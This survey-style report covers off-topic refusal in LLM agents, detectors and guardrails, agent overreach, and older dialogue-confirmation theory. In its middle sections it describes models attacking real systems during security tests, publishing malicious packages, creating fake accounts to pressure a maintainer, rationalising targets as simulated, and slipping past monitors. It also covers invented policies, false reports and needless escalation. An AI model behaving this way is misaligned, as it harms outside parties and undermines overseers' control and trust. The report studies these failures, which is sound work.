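This formula is the harmonic mean, so an agent that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. But R is an ordinary average, so success on plain questions can make up for failure on disguised ones. An agent that answered every legitimate question, refused every plain off-topic question and answered every disguised one would score 66.7. Qwen-3 refused almost every plain exam question but answered 71% of the disguised ones, which averages to a refusal rate of 64%.

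Mistral's score is two points higher, but it refused 27% of the legitimate questions as well as most of the disguised ones. If one request in ten were off-topic, about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes, even with no disguised questions. A bank whose customers mostly ask about their accounts would be better off with Qwen-3, despite its lower rank.

### Exam questions as off-topic requests

Exam questions suit a test of this size because they cover many subjects and have factual answers. Such answers leave little room for hedging or opinion, so a program can easily tell an answer from a refusal. The legitimate questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could not identify the off-topic ones by their format.

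OffTopicEval uses multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as virology, which a bank's customers are unlikely to ask. When users ask an LLM agent for something it cannot do, they probably stay close to its subject, as RoomLine's users did. BankHelper's prompt forbids advice on loans and investments, but the exam questions do not test whether the model would refuse to recommend a loan. The test therefore measures how well agents recognise out-of-domain requests but hardly covers out-of-application-scope requests. Requests close to the subject were much harder for the older detectors to catch, and a high score on OffTopicEval does not show that an agent would catch them.

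A small test of a drug discovery agent supports the same conclusion. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave the agent ten out-of-scope requests, including one to design a metal-organic framework, a porous material outside the class of molecules the agent handles. Its answers were clear and relevant, but it seldom recognised that a request was out of scope. Ten requests are too few to give a useful error rate.

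The exam questions also had a flaw that may have made some refusal rates look too low. A small LLM checked each question for relevance to only one randomly chosen agent, but Lei and colleagues then used the question for all 21. A nutrition question could thus pass the check against a travel assistant and then count as off-topic for a health assistant. This probably affects few of the results, since most exam questions have nothing to do with most of the agents.

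### Restating the policy or the question

The contents of a system prompt affect how well it keeps an agent on topic. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and restored them one at a time. With only the opening description of the agent's role, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. With four parts, which for BankHelper include the list of forbidden behaviour, it refused 33%. Adding the fifth part, on resisting attempts to change the rules, raised the rate to 73%. The rate peaked at 85% with six parts and fell to 71% with all eight. In their results, Mistral's acceptance rate for legitimate questions dropped from 91% to 72% with longer prompts, although Lei and colleagues conclude that longer prompts hardly affect such questions.

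The tests also included a reminder added after the user's message. One version told the model to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The other told it to reduce the message to the simplest question with the same meaning before deciding whether to respond.

Restating the policy raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.92 to 94.99. The model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. The score for Qwen-3 (30B) rose from 65.10 to 91.86. Simplifying the question usually helped less, but for GPT-5 it worked slightly better than restating the policy, raising the score from 89.04 to 92.17.

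The same reminder made some models accept fewer legitimate questions. Gemma-3's acceptance rate fell from 74% to 37%, and that of the smaller closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 19%. A developer would therefore have to test the reminder on each model and in each language, with both legitimate and off-topic requests.

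It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the restating. Both reminders required the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No", depending on whether it would respond. This makes the model more like a classifier, since it has to decide on scope before saying anything else. Lei and colleagues did not report a version with the yes-or-no decision alone, so the effect of the restating can't be separated from the effect of the decision.

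Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples of questions to answer and questions to refuse, and both scored lower afterwards. Gemma-3's score fell from 63.78 to 58.20. A small Qwen-3 model's score fell from 50.92 to 8.89 because it now answered 97% of plain off-topic questions. Each model had only one small training run, so the result doesn't rule out better training methods.

### What tests from 2026 add

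A search found no comparable tests of how well the leading models of 2026 keep to a subject. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had strong results, so their successors plausibly refuse most plain off-topic questions, but the older scores don't establish this.

Some recent studies have tested how well agents keep to limits on their actions, rather than on their subject. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each carried out 128 tasks. Under the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks ended with changes outside the user's intended scope. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised, none did. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents computer-security tasks that they could sometimes complete only by crossing a stated boundary. In those cases they crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs,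 depending on the model. Models of very similar ability differed considerably in how well they respected the boundary, so a more capable model may not keep to its subject better.

### Putting a separate detector back

Developers can also have a component other than the model that writes the reply decide whether a request is in scope. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) added an LLM to an intent classifier that already handled tens of thousands of interactions a day. The classifier proposes an intent, and a second program measures the error in reconstructing the request from patterns in the training examples. If the error is below a threshold, the system uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise, an LLM reads descriptions of the three most likely intents and either picks one or labels the request out-of-scope.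 The LLM only returns a label, so it cannot answer an off-topic question.

Zaera and colleagues trained the LLM without any real out-of-scope examples. They paired each ordinary request with three wrong intents, so that "out-of-scope" became the correct choice. Lane and colleagues used a similar idea, held-back topics, for their travel phrasebook.

The researchers tested the method on 6,492 real requests from the deployed system. When every request went to the LLM, training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40.3% to 69.8% and its accuracy on in-scope requests from 76.8% to 85.6%. However, only 50.8% of the requests that the trained LLM labelled out-of-scope were actually out of scope. On a public set of requests to an online gaming company, the method caught 75% of out-of-scope requests but assigned only 56% of in-scope requests correctly. A competing method caught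 95% of out-of-scope requests but assigned only 41% of in-scope requests correctly.

Another approach looks for signs of an unfamiliar subject inside the model. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as "financial performance". They recorded the ten strongest features in each layer of the model while it read in-scope text. From these records they estimated p(j | i), the probability that feature j is active in one layer when feature i was active in the layer before. A new request gets the score

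anomaly = average of −log p(j | i)

over all such pairs of features. A high score means that the request took an unusual path through the model. This detector, too, needs only in-scope examples.

Shaheen and Mendelson set their detector's threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope text and measured how much in-scope text it wrongly flagged. They used two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When requests about music, books and films were in scope and requests about weather and restaurants were not, the detector wrongly rejected 15% of in-scope requests with the smaller model and 32% with the larger. On CLINC150, a test set with 150 intents, the rates were 83% and 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that many of those intents activate overlapping features, so the detector cannot distinguish them from requests that fit no intent. Even the 48% rate would make a telephone service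 unusable, since it would turn away almost half of the legitimate callers.

Some of the detector's errors came from unclear boundaries between subjects. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, it accepted a technology story about Intel's profits. A person might well have done the same, and improving the detector would not settle whether such a story is in scope.

The third option is a topic guardrail, a separate classifier that reads the system prompt and the user's message and estimates how likely the message is to be off-topic. Developers thus regain an adjustable threshold, which a system prompt lacks. Chua and colleagues, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, wanted a guardrail that could be ready before a product had any users, so they trained small classifiers on pairs of system prompts and messages written by GPT-4o. On about 17,000 artificial pairs held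 back for testing, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic messages worked nearly as well. It caught 97% of them, and 94% of the messages it refused were off-topic.

Results on real messages look much worse. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, describe a guardrail for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained a small model on 250 real queries and 250 artificial off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries. It classified 76% correctly, and GPT-5.2, with a prompt written by another LLM, classified 72% correctly. Letting every query through would have scored 77%, because only 46 of the 200 were off-topic.

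Accuracy is a poor measure here because most queries were on-topic. Lakara and colleagues also report macro F1, which weights the two kinds of query equally. Their model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. These scores and the accuracy figures imply that their model caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 legitimate ones, while GPT-5.2 caught about 2 and wrongly flagged about 12. GPT-5, by contrast, refused 98% of plain exam questions. The two tests are not directly comparable because GPT-5.2 was working as a detector here. Off-topic queries from a bank's customers are probably also much closer to the bank's business than exam questions are.

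### Whether harmless answers matter

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They believe that a model that cannot recognise an obvious breach of its instructions should not be trusted with complicated policies, and that a harmless slip is a warning sign of more serious ones.

Two cases give this argument some support. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to write computer code, and another user got it to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. The next month, a customer of the parcel company DPD who couldn't get help with a missing parcel got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticizing the company. DPD blamed an update and switched the feature off. Both stories spread through screenshots that users posted, so they show what such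 chatbots could be made to do but not how often it happened.

Even a correct answer can do harm if it is off-topic. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure clinical-research software. If a user asks it which treatment a patient should have, a medically sound answer may still break professional rules or regulatory limits. Chua and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that drift into legal advice.

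The opposing view is that most off-topic answers do a company very little harm, while preventing them can do a lot. A bank loses almost nothing if its assistant names the capital of Peru, but it loses customers if a stricter prompt makes the assistant refuse them, as the reminder did with Gemma-3. A model that answers trivial off-topic questions may also still refuse dangerous ones, because its developers trained it to do so whatever the system prompt contains.

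OffTopicEval cannot settle this disagreement, since it did not measure whether the agents that answered exam questions were also more likely to do something harmful. Its results are mixed. Llama-3.3 became far easier to mislead after one slip, which fits the idea of lost control. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refused 78% of the disguised ones, so its willingness to answer off-topic questions was a poor predictor of how easily someone could trick it. Until someone tests the link directly, the subject of the answer seems a better basis for deciding how strict to be. A bank has good reason to block investment advice even if that causes some mistaken refusals, but much less reason to accept such refusals just to keep its assistant from discussing baseball.

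## Role-play, invented authority and overreach in LLM agents

An LLM agent can stay on topic and still go beyond its job. A bank's assistant that discusses only accounts may promise a fee waiver that the bank does not offer, or tell a customer that it has cancelled a card when it has not. Both are examples of overreach, which means acting, promising or claiming beyond the task or authority that the agent's developers gave it. One explanation is that language models continue whatever role or story is in the text so far, so an agent that has begun to write as a person, or as a player in an exercise, keeps playing that part. After agents attacked real systems during security tests in 2026, investigators tested this explanation directly.

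### Four failures

Role continuation means speaking or acting as though an assumed identity or a fictional situation were real. Invented authority means stating a policy that does not exist or claiming a power the agent lacks. A false report describes an action the agent did not take. An out-of-authority action is one the agent is technically able but not permitted to take.

| Failure | Example from a shop's service agent | How to check for it |
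|---|---|---|
| Role continuation | Offers to bring a parcel round in person | Compare the claim with what the agent is and where it is running |
| Invented authority | Says the shop refunds any order within a year, when the limit is 30 days | Compare the statement with the shop's policy |
| False report | Says it has issued a refund without having used the refund tool | Compare the statement with the log of tool calls |
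| Out-of-authority action | Issues a refund that needs a manager's approval | Compare the log with the agent's permissions |

Calling an event role continuation is partly a claim about what caused it. An agent may act on a fiction without ever mentioning it, and the fiction may lead it to make a false report or exceed its permission. The same event can then have two labels, one for the role continuation and one for the false report or exceeded permission.

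Promises are harder to classify. Suppose a shop wants a manager to approve any refund above $100, but its agent has a tool that can issue larger ones, and the agent tells a customer it will refund $300. This is invented authority, provided that "power" means permission rather than technical access. If it meant technical access, giving an agent a tool would authorize it to use the tool in any way the software allows. The promise is not a false report, because it is about the future, and it is not yet an out-of-authority action, because no money has moved. If the agent then issues the refund, it has also taken an out-of-authority action, but a program that compares its statements with the log will find that they agree. If the agent had the authority but never issued the refund, it would have broken a promise, which none of the four definitions covers.

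An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. If a refund tool returns an error and the agent announces success, the report is false regardless of the cause. If the tool wrongly returns "success" and the agent repeats it, the fault lies in the tool.

Permission can come from the company or the customer, and an action that affects the customer's money needs both. AT&T had authorised How May I Help You to place calls, but the caller who asked about a bill had not requested one. An LLM agent can also act without the customer's request, and it can do what a customer wants when the company forbids it.

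A company may also assign its agent an identity, for example by telling it to sign messages with a human first name. An agent that does so is following instructions, and the company is responsible for any deception. The agent is at fault if it goes on to invent a career or a body.

### Air Canada, Cursor and Project Vend

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages,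 plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't establish that an AI invented the policy, although people often cite it as an example of this. The tribunal would have ruled the same way if an employee had made the mistake in a prewritten answer. The case is therefore better evidence of who is liable for a false statement than of how language models come to make one.

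The support agent of Cursor, an AI code editor, is a clearer example of invention. In April 2025, some customers found that Cursor logged them out when they switched computers. One asked support for the reason and received a plausible answer, signed "Sam", that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI. After customers announced online that they were cancelling, Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and said that a recent security change might have caused the logouts. Cursor also began to label its AI support replies. Cursor had chosen the human name, which probably made the invented rule more convincing, but nothing suggests that a role caused the invention.

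Role continuation is much easier to see in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Its system prompt described it as a digital agent and specified that people at Andon Labs would do the physical work. On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs named Sarah. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another supplier, and later claimed to have visited the cartoon Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

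When employees objected that the agent could not wear clothes or deliver anything, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes that it had met the team and been told that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place, but the agent went back to normal business. Anthropic could not explain how the episode began or ended.

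This agent played a person although nobody had asked it to and its instructions began with a correct description of what it was. Role-play does not explain all of its failures, however. For a time, the agent also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, which it could have done without believing it was human. All three cases became public because they were embarrassing or strange, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

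### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. This is the simplest role-play explanation, and it fits what the models wrote as they worked. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that account and added a fourth incident.

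All four happened in exercises where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without its products' safeguards against hacking.

If a sincere belief in the simulation caused the attacks, correcting that belief should stop them. Anthropic tested this by changing the evidence the models saw at chosen points in the transcripts and rerunning them from there.

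| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What reduced its attacks in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | A flat statement that the system was live, or a fresh reminder of the scope |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company taking part in the exercise | Notices that it had no permission |
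| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Anthropic did not rerun this incident |

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. In its reasoning, it kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite plenty of evidence that they were real. When researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real at only three steps, about 1% of the total.

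Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly changed what it did. When the model saw additional signs of a real network just before it committed to its plan, its rate of acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% of reruns. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. The uploads by the original route stopped only when a line stated explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, the model searched for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

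The internal research model fits the role-play explanation better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. This was lucky, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. But its beliefs about what was real clearly affected its actions, because it always stopped when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the internet was simulated.

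Opus 4.7 invented an authority and acted on it, and its behaviour had little to do with fiction. It came across a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target, and attacked it. When the researchers interrupted the transcript with questions, 89% of the model's answers described the company as real and 75% claimed authorisation. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none. In reruns, a record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, and the model still interacted with the system about two thirds of the time. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions involved reading data rather than changing it. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

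Some of the overreach happened because the models lacked a legitimate way to stop. The research model's practice target had shut down automatically, so the model could not complete its task. When the researchers gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing the target. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but another configuration error blocked it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into somebody else's machine.

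Anthropic blames two tendencies, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found a simpler tendency to continue what the model was already doing. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before Mythos 5 acted, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Each rerun started partway through a transcript in which the model had already chosen a course of action, so the figures may exaggerate how often it would behave this way from the start of a task. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves, which depend on how another LLM judged the results.

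### The AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with some safety filters off and deliberately gives them open internet access, to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm.

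Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In its first technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the task with the facts corrected (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

When an agent's transcript grows too long for the model to read, software routinely replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model has written. In this incident, the summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which could have carried a fiction forward into later work. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in every replay. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real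 internet. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, while a simulator with no internet connection produced the responses to the model's actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications, counting runs in which it only prepared or attempted a harmful step. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

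Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning because an agent should not override a plain prohibition. But the prohibition's effect, a fall from 25 runs to 3, was far larger than that of all the facts together. A prohibition also worked much better than information for Opus 4.7. These models did not infer from a target being real that they must leave it alone.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were also one-sided. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of the model's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. About a third of the answers included the argument that an exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes what it is meant to prove. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds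 of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they concede that their evidence about training is indirect.

The simple form of the role-play explanation therefore doesn't fit Mythos 5, which had the correct facts available, could state them when asked, and attacked anyway. A looser form is still possible, in which a model might keep playing the attacker in an exercise whatever it would say about the target, and a direct question might take it out of that role only while it answers. The replays cannot distinguish this from motivated reasoning. Under either explanation, asking an agent whether an action is allowed is a poor way to predict whether it will take the action.

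The replays were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as unreal was right, but this probably doesn't explain the results for Mythos 5. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and stated in fewer than 10% that the responses to its actions were fabricated. The explanation is more plausible for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which made such attempts in 32% of runs but stated in 89% that the responses were fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay for that reason.

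Anthropic's later models did much better in the wider test. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected far more often that somebody was testing whether they behave as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or become better at recognising such tests.

### Judging authority in ordinary work

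Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The AISI experiments cover only security exercises, and evidence about more ordinary jobs comes from lower-stakes tests, mostly of older models.

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether models recognise the limits of a role in an institution. It uses 600 situations taken from sources such as air accident investigations and emergency management records. In each, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse, or escalate the decision to a higher authority. Each answer is correct in a third of the cases. Every request has four versions: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and supported by the claim that everybody else does it.

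Eight models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose correctly 59% of the time on average when they answered directly. Accuracy ranged from 41% for a small Qwen model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the Qwen model complied, it was right to do so only 41% of the time, little better than the 33% it would have scored by complying with every request. On average, the models gave the same answer to all four versions of a request in about 84% of situations, so pressure changed some decisions but cannot account for most of the errors.

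The researchers also split the judgement among three specialist agents, one each for policy, hidden harm and oversight, and a fourth made the final decision. Accuracy fell to 55%. The share of cases in which the system escalated a request that it should have granted or refused rose from 3.8% to 28.3%. With this arrangement, Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 93% of the time when it complied, up from 75%, but it needlessly escalated 42% of the requests that it should have settled itself, up from 7%. Sheshanarayana and Magar point out that all three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so the result does not apply to every arrangement of several agents. The models also only chose an answer and never had to carry it out. The AISI replay gives good reason to doubt that a model that chooses the correct answer would always act on it correctly.

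In customer service, agents are more likely to overreach by being too generous. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services from real exchanges on the social network X. An LLM played the customer and revealed the circumstances gradually, depending on how the agent responded. Another LLM scored how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and whether the outcome was fair. The researchers also recorded how much discretionary compensation each agent finally offered.

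Agents often offered money before finding out what had gone wrong. Larger offers did not mean better complaint handling, as Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower. In the retail complaints, however, Qwen offered 63% more, and simulated customers accepted its resolutions 94% of the time, compared with 86% for DeepSeek. A company that tracked only acceptance rates would therefore prefer Qwen despite its larger offers.

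Guidance on procedure improved the models' handling but had little effect on how much the better ones offered. GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, and its average offer fell by about 2%. Llama 3.3's score also rose, but its offers nearly doubled from a low level. The study scored the size and fairness of offers rather than whether they exceeded a limit, so it does not show how often the models invented authority. No money changed hands in the simulation, but a real customer may rely on such an offer, as Moffatt did, before anyone at the company has seen it.

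An agent can also become more generous with experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. A service agent whose records link refunds with happy customers may start to offer refunds that nobody requested. The company's policy and the model stay the same, and the agent's behavior changes only because it consults its records.

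To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past actions, the feedback on those actions and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the company. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote these histories by hand, the figure shows how easily a misleading record can sway a model but gives little evidence of how often working agents accumulate one. In a second experiment, a coding agent built up its own records over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

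### Where the older precedent ends

The call about a bill is a close precedent for an agent taking an action that nobody requested. Older systems offer little precedent for invented policies, because people wrote AT&T's prompts and even the web pages that Alexa read out. An agent like Cursor's can make up a rule and present it to the customer in the same tone as a real one.

Spoken dialogue systems also offer almost no precedent for agents acting outside their authority, because a fixed task list meant they could do little beyond what they were permitted to do. An agent with an open-ended tool such as a web browser, or a refund tool with no built-in limit, can take many actions that only a sentence in its instructions forbids.

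The older systems could also sound like people without behaving differently, because the wording of their spoken prompts did not affect what the dialogue manager did next. A fixed confidence threshold rejected the same scores at the end of a call as at the beginning. In an LLM agent, one model processes the persona, the rules and the task history together as text, which is how three turns of Mythos 5's own work could weaken a rule it had just followed.

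The logs also differ, because an LLM agent's written reasoning can argue for its own correctness, while the confidence scores in the older logs could be wrong but came with no such argument. When Anthropic ran new monitors that read such reasoning over the incident transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's account of a simulated environment.

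## When dialogue systems asked before acting

How May I Help You might not have placed a call for somebody who wanted to know about a bill if it had first asked whether the caller wanted to make a call and charge it to another number. Many dialogue systems asked such yes-or-no questions. But each question took time and could annoy the caller, and the same unreliable recogniser processed both the request and the answer. Designers had to decide which actions to confirm and how far to trust the reply.

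### Explicit and implicit confirmation

An explicit confirmation is a yes-or-no question asked only to check what the system has understood. RoomLine, the room-booking system, asked "Did you say 10 a.m.?" and waited for an answer. An implicit confirmation repeats what the system has understood inside the next question, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" If the time was right, the user gave the end time and the check took no extra turn, but if it was wrong, the user had to interrupt the booking to object. In an example from Bohus, a user answered this question with "I need a different time". The recogniser returned "can you details time", which RoomLine could not interpret.

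*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) explains why people find it hard to object when a system assumes something wrong. It quotes a call in which a Dutch timetable system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The question assumes the destination is Winsum, so a traveller who wants to go to Reuver has to reject that assumption as well as name a day. This traveller asked for Reuver four times, while the system assumed Winsum and then Utrecht. The system finally asked an explicit question about Zutphen, and when the traveller said no, it started over.

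People also check that they have understood each other, a process that Clark and Brennan (1991) call grounding. In *Grounding in Communication*, they argue that to ask a question, a speaker must both say it and get evidence that the listener has understood. The two people continue until both believe that the understanding is "sufficient for current purposes". The evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", a reply that fits the question, or simply continued attention. People do more when accuracy matters. In one example, a speaker reads out the book number "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the speaker says yes.

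Clark and Brennan stress that people look for positive evidence of understanding. If they looked only for signs of misunderstanding, they would often accept information with little justification. A system that confirms explicitly asks the user for positive evidence, whereas one that confirms implicitly may treat the lack of an objection as agreement.

### When a question is worth its cost

How much evidence is sufficient depends on what an error would cost. Let p be the probability that the system's interpretation is right, W the cost of a wrong action and A the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)W. Asking costs A whether or not the interpretation is right. If users always answer correctly, the system should act without asking only when

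(1 − p)W < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A/W

Suppose a question takes five seconds of the caller's time, so A = 5. If a wrong action wastes a minute, W = 60, and p must exceed 1 − 5/60, or about 0.917. If a wrong action does as much harm as 5,000 lost seconds, p must exceed 0.999.

A recogniser's output could rarely justify that level of certainty. In another of Bohus's examples, a user said "yes until noon", and the recogniser returned "guest until one" with a confidence score of 0.87. A developer would need about 3,000 interpretations with a given score, all of them correct, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand interpretations with that score are wrong. Bohus's whole experiment had fewer than 9,000 turns, spread across the full range of scores.

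W, the harm from a wrong action, includes whatever it takes to put things right. If a user can undo the action in a few seconds, W is small, and acting may be better than asking. If nobody can undo it, W is the full harm. As W grows, the required probability approaches 1 and eventually exceeds any score a recogniser can realistically produce. For actions with a W that large, a designer could therefore ignore the score and always ask.

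AT&T's train timetable system TOOT followed the same policy for a less serious reason. Searching the web for trains was slow, so TOOT always read back the cities, day and time and asked permission to search, as Litman and Pan (2000) explain in *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue*.

RoomLine usually decided how to handle a detail by its confidence score. It accepted a detail that scored above 0.8, confirmed it implicitly between 0.5 and 0.8, confirmed it explicitly between 0.3 and 0.5, and discarded anything lower. If the scores were true probabilities, accepting details at 0.8 would make sense if an error were five times as bad as an extra question. That ratio seems reasonable for a meeting time the user can still change. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, proposed deriving such thresholds from dialogue data and each task's downsides, including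 the consequences of failure.

The rule above assumes that users never agree to a wrong interpretation. If they do so with probability q, the expected loss from asking is A for the question itself plus (1 − p)qW for the errors that users miss. The table shows the total when p = 0.95 and A = 5.

| What the system does | W = 60 | W = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 3 | 250 |
| Asks, and users never wrongly agree (q = 0) | 5 | 5 |
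| Asks, and users wrongly agree one time in ten (q = 0.1) | 5.3 | 30 |
| Asks, and users wrongly agree half the time (q = 0.5) | 6.5 | 130 |

Asking before acting is worthwhile only if an error would do more than minor harm. If the harm would be serious, even a poor question is worth asking, but it doesn't make the action safe. With W = 5,000 and q = 0.1, the errors that get through cause an average loss of 25, five times the loss from asking the question.

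### Doing nothing as a third choice

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

Horvitz compares the three choices by their expected value, which produces two thresholds. Suppose the right action is worth 20 to the user and doing nothing is worth 0, with A = 5 and W = 60 as before. Asking is worth 20p − 5, so it beats doing nothing when p is above 0.25. Acting beats asking when p is above 0.917. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between the two thresholds and act above 0.917.

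The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window bothers someone more when they are concentrating on other work, so the program needs to be surer before it opens one. Horvitz's twelve principles include weighing the harm of "potentially bothering a user needlessly" and limiting the harm from wrong guesses. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. If it filled in an appointment, the user could edit the details before saving them. Horvitz reports no comparison of users with and without LookOut, so the paper supports this way of reasoning more than it supports any particular threshold.

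### How people answered wrong confirmations

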